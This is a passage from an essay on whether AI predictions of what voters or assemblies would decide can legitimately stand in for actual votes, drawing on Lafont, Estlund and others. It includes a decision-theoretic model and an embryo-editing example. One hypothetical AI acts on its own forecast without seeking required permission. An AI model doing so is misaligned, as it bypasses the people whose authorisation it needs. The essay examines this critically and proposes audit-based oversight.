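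Cristina Lafont objects that letting a panel decide for everyone else requires blind deference. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she defines deference as blind when people have no reason to expect the decision to match what they would choose if they had thought about it with the relevant information. Someone who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly in this sense, and so does someone who accepts a panel's majority verdict just because it is the majority's. If the panel split 60 to 40, an outsider has no more reason to think that the 60 share their values than that the 40 do.

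By this definition, relying on a forecast of the panel's majority would be just as blind, but relying on a model of oneself might not be. Park and colleagues' best agents matched people's own answers often enough to give some reason to expect agreement, and Lafont accepts that trusting an unreliable shortcut is mistaken rather than blind. But if an AI counts the predictions of millions of such models, each person is again accepting whatever answer most of the models gave.

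Other critics doubt that there is a collective verdict to predict before people deliver it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that no collective will exists apart from the procedures people use to express it. People's preferences depend on which options they think they have, and a secret ballot can produce a different result from a public one. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, apply similar reasoning to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Officials may want it to be accurate overall, while defendants may care more about being wrongly labelled dangerous. Shen and colleagues would have people debate these conflicts openly before looking for a majority, because a public forms around an issue as people discuss it.

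This argument proves less than it seems to, because people can predict things that don't exist yet, such as tomorrow's weather. An AI could in principle predict the views people would form by deliberating, though the simulated panels in the South Korean replay all ended up on the wrong side. But a forecast can't give anyone those views. If the assembly never meets, its members haven't heard the other side or changed their minds, and nobody can explain to the losers why they lost.

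Unlike most objections to forecasting, one raised by Revel and Pénigaud gets stronger as forecasts improve. They warn that anyone who claims to embody the people's will perfectly can use that claim to silence opponents. Voters can tell a politician that the public disagrees, but they would find it much harder to contradict a machine that had predicted public opinion correctly 99% of the time. Revel and Pénigaud would let AI summarise opinions to help people understand one another, but they reject any binding use.

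### Why nobody can ask about everything

Institutions settle routine matters by guessing what the people in charge would want. Civil servants answer letters for ministers, and American federal judges predict how a state's highest court would rule. Asking four million voters to spend ten minutes each on a question would take nearly 400 working years of their time. If an AI put even one routine question a week to the electorate, most people would soon stop reading them.

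Lafont doesn't oppose delegation, or shortcuts for people who know little about an issue, as long as they have some reason to expect a decision they would endorse. The disagreement is about how much citizens can hand over. Lafont reports Jane Mansbridge's view that deference isn't blind if citizens have authorised someone to decide and can withdraw the authorisation. Lafont replies that, by that standard, a dictatorship would count as a democracy if citizens could end it later.

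That is a good reply to a blanket transfer of power, but a collective body could give an AI a narrower mandate. Suppose an assembly agrees on a rule about hate speech. It could let the AI apply the rule to new posts for one year, but only where the AI is at least 95% sure the assembly would agree. The assembly would then review a random sample of the results. This is the best case for prediction because it satisfies Rawls's condition. The members actually met and voted on the mandate, so the AI isn't relying on a hypothetical vote.

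How far the mandate can be trusted depends on how well the assembly audits the AI's decisions. If the assembly reviews 20 decisions and agrees with all of them, it can be 95% confident only that it would reject fewer than about 14% of the rest. To get that figure below 5%, it would have to agree with 59 in a row. Someone other than the AI should draw the sample, and members should decide each case before they see the AI's answer, so that they don't simply approve it. With a pure procedure, these reviews are also the only way to observe a mismatch between the AI's answer and the assembly's.

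### Authority that depends partly on accuracy

Estlund takes a position between the two sides. If fairness were all that mattered, a government could replace elections with coin flips, which give everyone an equal chance of influencing the result and cost far less. Most people wouldn't accept the authority of a coin flip, and Estlund suggests this is because they expect voters' views to be at least somewhat intelligent. A defender of pure fairness can reply that a vote, unlike a coin flip, favours whatever most people want, but a good forecast does too, which makes it harder to explain why the vote is necessary.

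Estlund models democratic authority on the jury trial. A jailer who believes a convicted prisoner is innocent still has a duty not to release them, and if a jury acquits a defendant, nobody may punish that person privately. Within limits, the verdict binds people even when it is wrong. But they would have little reason to respect it if juries chose verdicts at random. A trial's authority therefore rests partly on its tendency to get the right answer, and Estlund thinks the same is true of democracy. The argument requires only modest accuracy, so Estlund does not need Condorcet's theorem, which he thinks faces fatal obstacles when applied to democracy.

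Estlund also holds that accuracy isn't sufficient. A procedure must do better than chance, and it must be the most accurate of those acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He compares political experts to a pope who really does know God's will. Atheists could still reasonably object to being coerced on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

An AI could be more accurate than an assembly and still fail this test, if people had reasonable doubts about the model or the company that trained it. A long public record might overcome those doubts on routine questions, where the AI's forecasts can be compared with many real verdicts. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (Peter, 2008), however, bases legitimacy on a fair process, without any independent standard for good outcomes, so a record of good outcomes couldn't make up for skipping the process.

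### Can legitimacy be a number?

The calculation of an assembly's break-even cost included a term, *G*, for the value of public acceptance. Researchers can measure acceptance, at least roughly. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 online workers on issues such as the minimum wage. All saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some also explored a display that showed an AI's predictions of how much other participants would support each policy, alongside recordings of those people describing their experiences. The display made participants see the decisions as more legitimate and trust the process more.

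In the experiment, the display raised acceptance without giving participants any more power, so a designer could raise *G* just by improving the presentation. Lafont argues that surveys of what people find legitimate can't establish what is legitimate. *G* can reasonably represent the benefits of acceptance, such as better compliance, but it doesn't measure authority.

The value of authority is hard to capture as a number in a cost calculation. Suppose acting without authority counts as a loss of 50 and a vote costs 60. An AI that was almost certain of the result would skip the vote to save money. As long as the loss is finite, a high enough cost could justify skipping any election. If the loss were infinite, the AI would have to call a vote even on minor decisions such as bus timetables.

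A better approach is to treat authority as a limit on what the AI may do. Let $A_0$ be the set of actions it may take without asking, and $A_y$ the set it may take after verdict *y*. Before subtracting the query cost, asking is worth

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y] \;-\; \max_{a\in A_0}\mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

Unlike in the usual formula and in Good's theorem, a "yes" here can make a new action available.

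Suppose a policy is worth 10 if the public would approve it and −10 if not, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking costs 3. The best choice depends on the forecast:

| Forecast chance of approval | AI that may act on its forecast | AI that needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 30% to 70% | Ask | Ask |
| Above 70% | Act without asking | Ask |

The two rules differ only when the AI is confident of approval. At 95% confidence, a verdict is worth only 0.5 to an AI that may act without one, but 9.5 to an AI that needs permission. Forecasts still help the second AI avoid asking for permission it is unlikely to get.

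The formula doesn't determine which actions need permission. If the AI decided that, it would be setting the limits of its own authority, so a law or the collective body has to specify those actions beforehand.

### Editing embryos without a vote

One of Lafont's examples is legalising gene editing in human embryos. Suppose a government's AI estimates a 90% chance that voters would allow its use to prevent a fatal inherited disease. With the values in the last example, an AI that is allowed to act on its forecast would recommend legalising it now, and one that needs permission would recommend a vote.

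Supporters of acting now can point out that more children will be born with the disease while the country prepares for a vote whose result is hardly in doubt. Lafont would reply that a forecast of "yes" leaves out the reasons. People might approve because they think editing is harmless, or because they think saving lives justifies the risk, and these reasons have different implications for the next case. Someone who believes that life begins at conception would also have to work out whether they can accept the decision without giving up that belief, and a forecast can't settle that for them. If the forecast replaced the vote, opponents of editing would lose their chance to persuade anyone.

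The vote seems the better choice here, even for someone who cares mainly about accuracy. Few countries have voted on anything similar, so there is little evidence that the 90% figure is right, and a campaign could change many minds. Prediction would be easier to justify after a vote. If voters approved editing for one disease and the law let the AI apply their decision to closely similar diseases, it could do so without calling a new vote each time.
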